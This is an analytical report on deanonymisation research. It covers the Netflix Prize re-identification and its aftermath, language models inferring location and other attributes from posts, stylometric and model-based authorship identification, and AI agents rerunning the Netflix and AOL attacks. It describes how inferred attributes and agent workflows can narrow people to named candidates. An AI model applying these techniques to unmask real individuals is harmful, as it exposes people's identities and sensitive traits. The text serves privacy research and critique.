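Real film ratings require far fewer than 24 facts because the bound allows for a very unfavourable case, in which hundreds of thousands of other subscribers each agree with the target on almost half of the target's ratings. Actual subscribers have much less in common. If no other subscriber agreed with the target on more than a tenth of the target's ratings, the same formula would give seven facts. Rare films reduce the number further, since a film with 100 raters leaves at most 100 candidates. Dates also help, because a popular film's ratings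 are spread over months or years.

### Simulated attackers

To find out how many facts were enough in practice, Narayanan and Shmatikov simulated attackers. They drew a record at random, took a few of its ratings, introduced errors and searched the whole file for the record. Ko and colleagues used a smaller version of this test for their AI agents in 2026. The main results were:

| Ratings known to the attacker | Dates known to the attacker | Records singled out |
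|---|---|---|
| 8, of which 2 may be completely wrong | Within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 | Within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 of films outside the 500 most rated, of which 2 may be wrong | None | 84% |

Even when two ratings were not enough to identify a record, they ruled out nearly all the other candidates. For these 32 percent of records, the attacker needed about 3 more bits of information, compared with 19 at the start.

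Without dates, two films are no longer enough, and the 84 percent in the last row depends on the attacker knowing about less popular films. Among subscribers, 90 percent had rated at least five films outside the top 500, and 80 percent had rated at least ten. An attacker might not hear about these films, though, since people may be more likely to talk about films that others have seen. When the attacker had approximate dates, the popularity of the films mattered less.

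An attacker who has only a shortlist can also narrow it if they know roughly how many films the target has rated, or when the target joined Netflix. In some of the simulations, knowing the number of rated films to within 50 percent more than doubled the chance of finding the right record.

The percentages in the table apply only to targets who are in the file, and seven out of eight subscribers were not. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore ran the search twice for each target, once with the target's record in the file and once after deleting it, when the right answer was that there was no match. With enough known ratings, the method gave the right answer with high probability in both runs. After the deletion, it usually reported no match because no other record stood out by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

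Deleting a record shows what happens when the target is missing, but not whether the seven-eighths of subscribers left out of the file included near-doubles of people in it. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that they probably did not. If every subscriber had a near-double among the four million, about one person in eight in a random one-in-eight sample would have their double in the sample too. Such pairs would be easy to see, and the file contained very few.

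However, the sample was not quite random. The distribution of ratings per subscriber has a jump that random selection would not produce, and the researchers suspect that Netflix chose mainly people with more than 20 ratings. This hardly weakens the argument about doubles, since only a very peculiar selection would remove one member of each pair. But the percentages describe fairly active users, and someone who had rated only a handful of films would have given an attacker less information.

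A bigger limitation is that the simulated attackers got their facts from the Netflix file itself. A real colleague may talk about films she saw at the cinema and never rated on Netflix, or rated there two years later. The simulations allowed for two wrong films out of eight and for dates two weeks off, but nobody had measured how large such errors are in real conversations or on other websites. The simulations also do not measure how often an attacker could obtain the necessary facts, and neither do the uniqueness counts for phone and card data.

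### The comparison with IMDb

Narayanan and Shmatikov took their outside information from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate and discuss films in public, often under their real names. IMDb's terms of service restricted automated collection, so they used only about 50 users. These public ratings were messier than the simulated ones. Many of the films were not in the Netflix data, some users had commented on a film without rating it, and while some people rated a film on both sites at the same time, others rated it at different times. But the attacker could use everything a person had posted, which might be far more than eight ratings.

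Two of the users matched a Netflix record strongly. The best record was about 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up for one user and 15 for the other. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2. The first match relied mainly on the star ratings and the second mainly on the dates.

One of the two Netflix records contained ratings of films about politics and religion and of films with gay themes. Narayanan and Shmatikov write that nobody should infer a person's views from film ratings alone, but that in many workplaces opinions on such films would be sensitive. They say the person's public ratings did not reveal this information, but they do not describe those ratings, so readers cannot judge how much the match added.

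Such a link can also do harm later. In the paper's example, someone has already linked a subscriber named Alice to her Netflix record, and she then opens a new account under the name Ecila. If Ecila discusses enough of the films that Alice rated on Netflix, anyone with the file can trace the new account to Alice.

Critics have focused on how few people the researchers linked. An editor's note in KDnuggets' *Anonymity of Netflix Prize Dataset Broken* (2007) pointed out that the researchers found strong matches for only two of a few dozen users, and concluded that the method might expose an "extreme few" subscribers. In 2014 Cavoukian and Castro divided the two matches by all 480,189 people in the file to get a re-identification rate of 0.0004 percent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification* repeated the figure and compared it to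 the odds of being struck by lightning.

That percentage is meaningless because the researchers searched for only about 50 people, not 480,189. Even if all 50 had been Netflix subscribers, only about six would have been in a random sample of one in eight, and the true number may have been lower. Two matches could be a third of the possible matches, or all of them. The test is too small to show whether the attack's success rate is high or low, and the paper calls it a proof of concept that implies nothing about the share of IMDb users an attacker could identify. Narayanan and Felten compare the calculation to dismissing a flaw in a car's security system because somebody has so far demonstrated it on only one car in a million. Schneier (2007), in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, had described the result more accurately, writing that the researchers had undone the anonymity only of sampled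 users who had also rated films on IMDb, not of the whole dataset.

A more serious objection is that nobody confirmed the two matches. Narayanan and Shmatikov had no list of correct answers and relied on the size of the gap. A gap of 28 standard deviations can't be converted into a probability of error, because the scores may not follow a bell curve. The contrast with the other users is better evidence. If large gaps arose by chance, some of those users should have had gaps of 5 or 10. The deletion test also supports the matches, because strangers' records seldom stood out by even 1.5. The two matches are therefore very probably right. The comparison with other users also suggests that a threshold of 1.5 would have been too low here, since it would have accepted any user with a gap between 1.5 and 2. With real outside data and no confirmed answers, the researchers in effect required a much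 larger gap.

The only independently confirmed matches were for the two acquaintances, whose identities the researchers knew from the start. But those matches used complete Netflix histories with hundreds of ratings, so they provide little evidence of how well the attack works for someone who knows only eight ratings.

Barth-Jones, the critic of Sweeney's Weld study, took a middle position in a reply that the Future of Privacy Forum published below its article. He called the evidence from the Netflix attack "extremely thin" but the algorithm "intelligently designed", and he proposed testing it on a random sample from another sparse dataset, with realistic assumptions about what an intruder knows. "Extremely thin" fairly describes the evidence from the IMDb comparison, but not the simulations, which covered the whole file and are the main evidence that a few approximate facts are enough to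 identify someone.

### The lawsuit and the cancelled second contest

Narayanan and Shmatikov published a first draft of their paper two weeks after Netflix released the data, but the contest continued for almost three years. Netflix announced a sequel on 6 August 2009. The new dataset would have included customers' demographic details as well as their viewing, so an attacker could have combined film ratings with the kind of demographic information Sweeney used.

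Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, contacted Netflix on 13 October 2009 and set out their concerns in writing three weeks later, according to a letter from Mithal (2010), an FTC official. They cited the 2008 paper and asked whether the release would be consistent with what Netflix had told customers about disclosing their information.

On 17 December subscribers filed a class action in a federal court in California. The complaint, which gave Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009) its title, accused the company of knowingly disclosing sensitive information about some 480,000 people. Courthouse News reported that one plaintiff sued as "Jane Doe" and that the complaint described her as a lesbian mother from Ohio. The plaintiffs relied partly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law against disclosing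 the rental records of identifiable customers. They argued that the ratings had become "a permanent public record on the Internet", and they were right, because Netflix could not recall copies that contestants and others had already downloaded.

Netflix cancelled the sequel on 12 March 2010. Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) attributed the decision to the lawsuit, but the FTC had raised its concerns two months before anyone sued. In the announcement, quoted in TheWrap's *Whoops! Netflix Gets Caught by FTC, Cancels Contest*, Netflix's product chief Neil Hunt mentioned both an understanding with the FTC and a settlement with the plaintiffs. Netflix promised the FTC that it would consult agency staff before releasing any future dataset and give the data only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. The FTC closed its investigation without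 deciding whether Netflix had broken the law. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether ratings without names can count as identifiable rental records. Narayanan and Shmatikov had raised that question in 2008 and left it to lawyers.

The two researchers had not wanted the contest to end. *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), which they wrote three days later, calls the cancellation sad and recalls that one of them had called the dampening of research the "worst possible outcome" of privacy studies. They had assumed that Netflix would learn from the first release and, for instance, limit a second one to customers who had agreed to take part.

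By 2019 researchers had re-identified people from social networks, browsing histories, DNA, writing style and program code. Looking back on the decade, Narayanan and Shmatikov recommended that data holders should have to show that nobody can link their data to individuals, rather than critics having to show that somebody can. The Netflix case illustrates why, since the company offered an assurance without evidence and nobody could test it until the file was public. But such proof is very hard to provide for detailed individual records, because it would have to cover everything an attacker might know now or find out later. A strict version of the rule would have prevented the first Netflix contest as well as the second.

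They still see some value in removing names, for example to make employees less tempted to look up people they know. They also observe that most commercial linking of companies' databases does not need attacks as sophisticated as theirs. The records companies exchange often include a scrambled version of a customer's email address or phone number. If two companies scramble the same address in the same way, they get identical results and can match the records directly.

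## What language models infer from posts: location, other attributes and authorship

The attacks on census, card and film data all started with a table. A forum post has no columns for town or occupation, so someone has to work them out from the text. Researchers call this attribute inference, which means estimating a fact about a writer, such as city, age or job, from text that does not state it. It used to take a patient human reader, but a language model now does it in seconds for a few cents.

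### How a post reveals a place

Suppose that copperfinch, the invented electrician, had never named the town but had posted this one December afternoon:

> Snow since dinner time so the infirmary sent all the contractors home. £2.60 for a bacon teacake at the bus station and the day ticket's gone up to a fiver. Dark before four again.

In most of England a teacake is a sweet bun with currants, but in parts of Yorkshire and Lancashire it is a plain bread roll, which is much more likely to have bacon in it. "Dinner time" for midday also suggests the north of England. Only some towns in that area have a hospital called an infirmary. The price of a day ticket can be checked against bus companies' fares, and the snow against weather records for that date. If an account posts nothing between midnight and six every night, British time, its owner probably lives in or near that time zone, unless they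 work nights.

Some of these clues overlap, since the pound sign, the dialect and the early darkness all suggest Britain. Even a correct guess at the town is much weaker evidence of identity than the timed locations in phone records, four of which were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

Before language models, software could estimate location from text, but only after special training. *Geocoding Without Geotags* (Harrigian, 2018) introduced the first such method for Reddit, a large discussion site whose users mostly post under invented names. Reddit posts carry no coordinates, so Harrigian derived location labels from what users had written, then trained models on the labelled users. A general language model doesn't need this preparation, because its training text already covers regional food, bus fares and traffic rules.

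### The first broad test on real posts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models infer personal attributes from posts, using 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make one.

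The researchers took the comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something personal, including many forums for particular cities. They then read the profiles themselves and recorded up to eight attributes for each, noting how certain they were and how hard each attribute was to work out. They could see which forum a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, but the models had neither aid.

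The labellers were at least "quite certain" of 1,066 labels. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5 percent of them, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent. GPT-4 was the most accurate of nine models. Llama 2, which anyone could download, reached 51 percent in its smallest version and 66 percent in its largest.

| Attribute | Labels | Share of the 520 profiles | GPT-4's first guess correct |
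|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 232 | 45% | 86.2% |
| Sex | 279 | 54% | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 8% | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 32% | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 23% | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 14% | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 22% | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 8% | 62.5% |

The third column matters as much as the last because the accuracy figures cover only attributes that a human reader had inferred with some confidence. The labellers found a usable location for fewer than half of the profiles and an occupation for one in seven, even though they had picked forums where people talk about themselves. Most profiles were short (up to 4,000 characters), and longer ones would presumably reveal more.

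The scoring was also lenient. An age counted as correct if it was within five years. A location had to be only as precise as the label. If the labellers had recorded just a country, naming the country was enough, so the 86 percent is not the share of users whose town GPT-4 found.

Some of the locations took little inference. The labellers rated 73 of their original 251 location labels as very easy, typically because the writer had more or less stated the answer. To test GPT-4 without such statements, Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to mask places, organisations, dates and similar details in every comment. The model still got about 55 percent of the locations right, so a good part of its success must have come from clues like the hook turn.

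The labelling took two people about a week, or 112 working hours, which would have cost around 2,250 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about 20 dollars, or four cents a profile. It was faster partly because it ran eight requests at once, but a single profile still took only 5 to 20 seconds, compared with an average of 13 minutes for a person. GPT-4 inferred little that a careful reader could not, but it made reading that carefully cheap enough to apply to everyone on a forum.

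### What agreement with human guessers measures

The labels for the 520 users were human guesses that the users themselves never confirmed. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the human labels, and it could be higher or lower than the model's true accuracy. A correct answer from GPT-4 counted as an error if the human was mistaken, and a wrong answer counted as correct if both relied on the same stereotype, for example about who posts in a forum on make-up.

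Staab and colleagues had a second person relabel about a quarter of the data. Where both labellers were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 matched 92.7 percent of those 222. Careless labelling therefore probably lowered GPT-4's measured accuracy by a few percentage points. But two people with the same background can share misconceptions, so their agreement does not show that the labels are correct.

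A smaller experiment in the same paper had more reliable labels to check against. It used Twitter accounts from a 2018 research competition, labelled with each author's sex. GPT-4 was right for 1,715 of 1,900 accounts, or 90.2 percent. The best specialised system in the competition had reached about 82 percent on a different selection of accounts. GPT-4 had scored higher on Reddit, at 97.8 percent for the same attribute, probably partly because the Reddit test dropped any profile that had left the human labellers unsure, while the competition scored every account, including those whose tweets gave no hint.

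Memorization can also inflate a score. The comments were public for years before GPT-4's training, so a model might have recalled a user instead of inferring anything. Staab and colleagues gave several of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked them to complete the text. The models reproduced a few well-known jokes, web addresses and other widely copied passages, but nothing specific to these users. This rules out word-for-word recall, but not a vaguer familiarity with someone who posts a lot, which researchers found in newer models three years later.

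### AutoProfiler

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built AutoProfiler, a system of four agents. One plans, one collects a user's posts, one extracts personal facts from them in small batches, and one reconciles contradictions. The researchers report that five different models gave the right name for 85 to 92 percent of accounts, and GPT-5 for 95 percent.

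Those accounts belonged to verified public figures on Twitter. Du and colleagues masked the names, places, organisations and numbers in the tweets and had AutoProfiler build a profile from the remaining text. They then gave the profile to GPT-4, told it that the person was a well-known public figure, and asked for the name. There are not many such people, and GPT-4's training data included a lot about them. The result shows that masked tweets can still contain enough information to identify a public figure, but it doesn't measure how often the method would identify anyone else.

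The figures for single attributes apply more widely. AutoProfiler's inferences from masked tweets were right 82 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model and the group of users. For the public figures, a second copy of GPT-4 checked the inferences from its own knowledge. For academics and doctoral students, the researchers compared the inferences with home pages and professional profiles, and accuracy was 83 to 91 percent. These are among the few results in this field that were checked against real answers.

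The researchers also ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had an average of 857 posts and comments each. They had no correct answers for these users, so two of the researchers judged whether each of 1,000 sampled inferences was correct. They accepted every inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was 98 percent of the sample. A judge with only the user's posts can confirm that an inference follows from them, but not that the user was telling the truth or that the obvious reading is right. Accuracy was lower on Twitter, where the facts could be checked, which suggests that some of the accepted inferences were false, although the masking also made the Twitter task harder.

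AutoProfiler found an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, though fewer than 5 percent of users had revealed a direct identifier such as a name. Users who wrote more about sensitive matters tended to reveal fewer identifying details, so people seem to manage the trade-off between the two to some extent.

For the ten users with the most identifying profiles, the researchers used the inferred attributes as search filters on LinkedIn. Each search left fewer than five people. For one user, only one person matched the location, occupation, education and sex, and that person's age and language also matched. Like the two IMDb matches in the Netflix study, this match is plausible but unconfirmed. Because the ten users were chosen for being easy to identify, the results don't show how easily the average user could be identified.

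### Newer models and other kinds of text

Du and colleagues also compared methods on SynthPAI, a public set of comments by 300 invented people whose attributes are known exactly. With GPT-4, the method of Staab and colleagues got 80.0 percent of locations right and AutoProfiler got 88.1 percent. With GPT-5, the figures were 84.5 and 89.7 percent. Compared with the earlier method on GPT-4, dividing the work among agents therefore raised accuracy more than switching to GPT-5 did. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since a post can fit two cities equally well. Invented comments may contain clearer clues than real ones, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of text differ considerably.

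*Coordinates from Context* (2025) used language models to convert complex descriptions of places into map coordinates. The researchers worked with Wikipedia text, which is formal and impersonal, but warned that the same technique could reveal the locations of people who post on social media. Conversations with chatbots are also revealing. In *PromptPET*, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that even after personal identifiers were removed, a single request to a chatbot yielded an average of 1.9 labels from a standard advertising list of interests and characteristics.

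People find it hard to judge what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans what a model could infer from text snippets, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

Photographs can reveal a location more exactly than text, but accuracy depends heavily on the picture. According to *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60 percent of the images in one collection within a kilometre of the right spot, but only 12.5 percent of those in another. In a small test in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), GPT-5 located 20 percent of photographs to within a kilometre and Claude Opus 4.5 23 percent. Where they gave an answer, their median errors were about 5 and 3 kilometres respectively. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) found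 that adding a revealing caption to a Korean street photograph improved accuracy more than using a larger model did. The models also tended to guess major cities, which gives some protection to people who live elsewhere.

### When every attribute is a guess

Sweeney knew William Weld's date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Someone who starts from posts has only estimates, and the errors compound. Take a city of 500,000 people. Sex halves the number of candidates to 250,000, a trade that one person in 1,000 practises reduces it to 250, and one of 80 equally common birth years leaves about three. If each of the four guesses, including the city, is right 85 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right with a probability of

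$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52$$

In the other 48 percent of cases, the attacker gets a list of about three people that does not include the target, and nothing in the list shows that the target is missing.

More guesses make it less likely that all of them are right, but they also remove strangers from the list. Suppose the attacker adds a fifth and then a sixth attribute, each of which fits one person in ten, and again guesses each with 85 percent accuracy. The attacker accepts only people who fit every guess, picks one at random if several do, and makes no identification if nobody does. If wrong combinations are as common in the population as right ones, the results are:

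| Attributes guessed | All guesses right | Expected number of people who fit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 3.1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 44% | 0.31 | 38% | 64% |
| 6 | 38% | 0.03 | 37% | 94% |

With four attributes, an attacker must usually choose among several people even if every guess is correct. Adding a fifth attribute more than doubles recall. Adding a sixth lowers recall slightly but raises precision to 94 percent, because a wrong combination of six attributes usually fits nobody, and the attacker can tell from the empty list that something is wrong. Inaccurate guesses therefore protect many individual users, but an attacker who processes thousands of accounts can still collect a smaller number of reliable names.

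In practice, a model's errors about a person are not independent. A user who jokes about being a retired admiral may mislead a model about age, sex and occupation at once. When errors cluster, more profiles are either entirely right or badly wrong than if the errors were independent. If each of four guesses has an 85 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right can range from 40 to 85 percent, depending on how often the errors coincide.

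The accuracies that Staab and colleagues measured for location, sex, occupation and age multiply to 47 percent, close to the 52 percent in the example. But the inferred ages were correct only to within five years. An attacker who allows for that has to accept 11 birth years instead of one, which increases the list from 3 people to about 34. Only 14 percent of the profiles had an occupation label. For most users in that dataset, these four attributes would not have been enough to link their posts to a name.

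An attacker can also keep candidates who don't match one of the model's guesses. Under Narayanan and Shmatikov's scoring rule for the Netflix data, a candidate could lose points for a mismatch and still rank first, and the same idea works for inferred attributes. Keeping the model's second and third guesses helps too, although three options each for city, trade and birth year can make the list of candidates up to 27 times as long.

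### Writing style as a separate signal

A writer who reveals no personal facts can still have a recognisable style. Stylometry, the study of style as evidence of authorship, dates in its modern form from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace worked out which of a very few candidates had written the disputed *Federalist* papers. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested stylometry with 100,000 candidates.

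*Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post about the study, gives the example that people use "since" and "because" in different proportions. That ratio typically gives less than one bit of information about the writer. Singling out one author among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so the researchers combined about 1,200 features, including the frequency of capitalised words and patterns of sentence structure. Among individual words, they counted only function words, such as "since", and left out those that would reveal the topic.

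To test the method, they removed three posts from a blog and used the software to search 100,000 blogs for the one the posts came from. The top-ranked blog was correct 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 percent for a random guess, and the correct blog was among the top 20 in 35 percent of cases. As in the Netflix attack, the software could withhold an answer if the best candidate did not stand out. Withholding answers raised precision from 20 to over 80 percent but halved recall.

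Posts from a single blog usually have the same tone and purpose, which makes them easier to match. The researchers therefore also collected about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on their Google profiles, and tried to identify one blog in each pair from the other. Accuracy fell to about 12 percent, though precision could be raised to over 50 percent by halving recall. This result is more relevant to someone who keeps a professional account and a private one. According to the blog post, people could defeat the method by deliberately changing their style.

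### Writers a model already knows

The 2012 software compared an anonymous text with samples that the researchers supplied. A large language model may need no samples because its training data already includes the author's work. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished political column (SFist, *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words*, 2026). She describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* how she ruled out leaks from her own account by using a private browser window, a friend's computer and a direct connection to the model. She notes that much of her writing is public, but the model also identified her from a school progress report, which was far from her usual subjects.

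Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes a similar test by the columnist Megan McArdle, whom the model named from 1,441 words of one unpublished novel and 1,132 words of another. In *Claude knows who you are*, a writer who counts himself among the most minor internet personalities reports the same result with his own texts, including posts from his website. Piper's and McArdle's passages were unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised them. But people whom the model fails to name have less reason to write about it, so such reports cannot show how common recognition is.

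*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could name the author of a single text without web search, a list of candidates or writing samples. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. A co-author who had helped organize the conference ran the test alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55 percent of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49 percent, and the openly available DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5 percent.

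Reviewers for such a conference publish papers under their own names, so the models' training data probably included much of their other work. Desai and colleagues also asked for the username behind each of 1,258 new comments from 860 Reddit users. Fable 5.2 was right for 31 percent of comments. Its accuracy was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13 percent for those with 1 to 50 posts there, and 2 percent for those with none. It was right for 79 percent of comments in a forum on the programming language C++ and 13 percent in one on anthropology.

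The researchers then asked the model to rate its familiarity with each username from 0 to 3, and ran the test five times. It was right in all five runs for 93 percent of comments by users it rated 3, and for 0.4 percent of comments by users it rated 0. Recognition from memory is therefore a serious risk for prolific writers but, so far, almost no risk for people who are barely familiar to the model. But when the researchers let Fable 5.2 reason for as long as possible, its accuracy rose from 8 to 38 percent on slightly familiar accounts and from zero to 8 percent on unfamiliar ones.

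Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results. All the Reddit comments appeared after the release of Opus 5.5, which still named 17 percent of the usernames. Fable 5.2 came out shortly after the comments, but its main training data ended in June 2026, months before they appeared.

Reddit shows a username next to every comment, so the real danger is that a model will link someone's secret second account to their main one. The Reddit test did not simulate this, because it used comments from the main account, written in the forum where the user was already active. People often open a second account to write about something else, and the 2012 study found that accuracy fell by almost half when the two texts came from different blogs. The ICML test is better evidence on this point, because a confidential review differs in purpose and form from a published paper.

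The models used more than style. For each of 34 new papers on language technology, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was a co-author of the paper in 12 percent of cases. The figure was 53 percent with the title and abstract, and 76 percent when the model was given the full text and had to name an author. Information about who works on what therefore explains much of the success with papers. In a set of 1,559 public journal reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80 percent of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17 percent of the rest. It also did better on longer stories, naming the writer of 14 percent of those under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000, with about 30 stories in each group.

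A user of such a model can also tell which answers to trust from its stated confidence. Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 percent confidence in a quarter of its answers on the public texts, and 87 percent of those answers were right. The model's stated confidence is too low, so a confident answer puts the writer at more risk than the figure suggests.

### Writers a model does not know

For everyone else, an attacker still needs samples to compare with the anonymous text. Language models are good at matching texts to authors when there are few candidates. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama 3, given one known text from each of ten authors, correctly identified who wrote a film review or blog post about 85 percent of the time. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate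 small model for each of eight authors, using that author's books. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the other seven. The method also confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

Choosing among ten authors takes only 3.3 bits, though, and a book supplies far more evidence than a comment. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) cites an estimate by the stylometry researcher Jacques Savoy that attribution becomes highly reliable at around 10,000 words. It also cites a finding that, for the same number of posts, people with a distinctive style and narrow interests are much easier to re-identify than people with a common style and varied interests. This suggests that copperfinch's interest in valve radios makes the account easier to re-identify, even from posts that mention neither the town nor the trade.

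Getting the right person onto the list of candidates is the harder step. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave news articles without bylines to an agent built on GPT-4.1. Using web search and its own knowledge, the agent included the real author in a list of 20 candidates for 1.2 percent of articles, and in a list of 100 for 21 percent. When the researchers supplied a database of journalists and samples of their work, the real author was among the top 20 for 78 percent of articles and among the top 100 for 93 percent.

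GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer agents search much better. But the agent rarely found the right name without a prepared database, even though journalists sign their work and the web should contain plenty of samples from each of them. The database also made the task easier because it came from the same collection of articles as the test and left out only some of the authors. An attacker who wants to link two accounts on large forums can often build such a database from public posts, and then compare what users say about themselves as well as how they write.

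## The Netflix and AOL attacks repeated with AI agents

Narayanan and Shmatikov designed a scoring formula to match film ratings, and in 2006 reporters read through search histories from the internet company AOL to find out whose they were. Ko and colleagues gave both tasks to AI agents, with instructions in ordinary language. Because they reused the old data and changed only the attacker, their study is the most direct test of how much expertise such attacks still require.

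### Film ratings

The researchers drew three random pools of 1,000 subscribers each from the Netflix file. For each target, they took two, four, six or eight of the person's ratings and added errors. Each star rating had a 50 percent chance of moving up or down by one, and each date shifted by up to 21 days in either direction. The agent had to find which of the pool's 1,000 rating histories these ratings came from. The agents ran on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, two models from 2025. They could open files and run code but not search the web, and the researchers instructed them only in general terms to compare films, stars, dates and overall rating patterns.

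For comparison, Ko and colleagues ran the classic hand-built method on the same pools, once allowing dates to differ by up to 14 days and once by up to 21. The table gives the percentage of targets matched correctly:

| Ratings known | Classic method, 14 days | Classic method, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 79.2 ± 5.0 | 53.3 ± 19.2 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 ± 2.2 | 97.3 ± 2.8 |
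| 6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 ± 3.8 | 93.1 ± 8.4 |
| 8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 ± 0.7 | 97.3 ± 3.5 |

GPT-5 has a large advantage only with two ratings, and with eight there is almost no room for improvement. The paper's summary compares GPT-5's 79.2 percent with the classic method's 56.0, but 60.2 is the fairer comparison. The 56.0 figure uses a 14-day tolerance, which rejects about a third of the correct dates because the researchers had moved dates by up to 21 days.

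Part of the remaining gap may come from more frequent guessing. The classic method gives no answer when the best record does not stand out, and the success rate counts that as a failure. Ko and colleagues found that when Claude failed, it often did not choose among several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 more consistently used small differences in dates and star ratings to choose one. Guessing carries no penalty in this test, because every target is in the pool. Ko and colleagues did not repeat the 2008 test in which each target's record was missing from the file, so the rerun does not measure how often GPT-5 would pick someone else's record in that case.

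The ± figures show how much the results varied across the three pools. If they are standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's average with two ratings runs from about 6 to 100 percent, too wide to tell whether Claude is better or worse than the classic method. GPT-5's interval runs from about 67 to 92 percent, still above the classic method. Chance differences between targets are unlikely to explain Claude's wide spread, because even with only 50 targets per pool they would typically move the result by about 7 percentage points, not 19. Claude also did worse with six ratings than with four, although more ratings should make the task easier. More likely, the agent approached the same task differently from run to run. Someone with a single target could get around this by running the agent several times.

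A pool of 1,000 is much easier to search than the original 480,189 records. Suppose two approximate ratings fit one stranger in 10,000. The target would then be the only match in a pool of 1,000 about nine times out of ten, but in the full file about 48 strangers would match too. Pool size matters little with eight ratings, since the classic method singled out 99 percent of records in the full file when it also had dates accurate to within 14 days. With two ratings, GPT-5 would probably do much worse on the full file than it did here.

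It is hard to say how much worse the agents would do in a larger pool. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives the example of a method that identifies 99 percent of people in a pool of 100 and 80 percent in a pool of 1,000. The law predicts that the same method would identify only about 21 percent in a pool of 10,000. But in *Expanding the attack surface*, an attack on location and grocery records, which are sparse like film ratings, lost accuracy only slowly as the dataset grew. The scaling law can't be applied to the agents because it requires success rates for at least two pool sizes, and Ko and colleagues measured only one. Running the same agents on pools of 100 and 10,000 would have answered much of the question.

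The rerun shows that an attacker no longer has to design a matching method. GPT-5 may not have invented its approach, since its training data very probably included descriptions of the Netflix attack, but an attacker's model would have the same advantage. Obtaining true facts about the target is still the harder step. Ko and colleagues took the "known" ratings from the Netflix file itself, as in the 2008 simulations, and did not repeat the comparison with IMDb.

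### The AOL search histories

In early August 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches for academic research. According to the description that came with the file, AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), the searches came from 657,426 users between 1 March and 31 May of that year. Each line gave the text and time of a search and, if the user had clicked on a result, the site's domain. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but all of a user's searches carried the same number, so anyone could read three months of them in order.

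AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it. In a statement reproduced in *AOL* (Arrington, 2006), a spokesman called the release "a screw up". He said AOL had attached no personal data to the accounts, but conceded that searches can contain it. *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reports that some of the searches included Social Security numbers. AOL's chief technology officer left, and the company fired two other employees.

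*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two *New York Times* reporters traced one of the users. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular housing development, and for several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that she had made them and agreed to discuss them publicly. Her case also shows how a correct match can lead to false conclusions. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, which might suggest that she was ill, but she said she routinely researched medical conditions for her friends.

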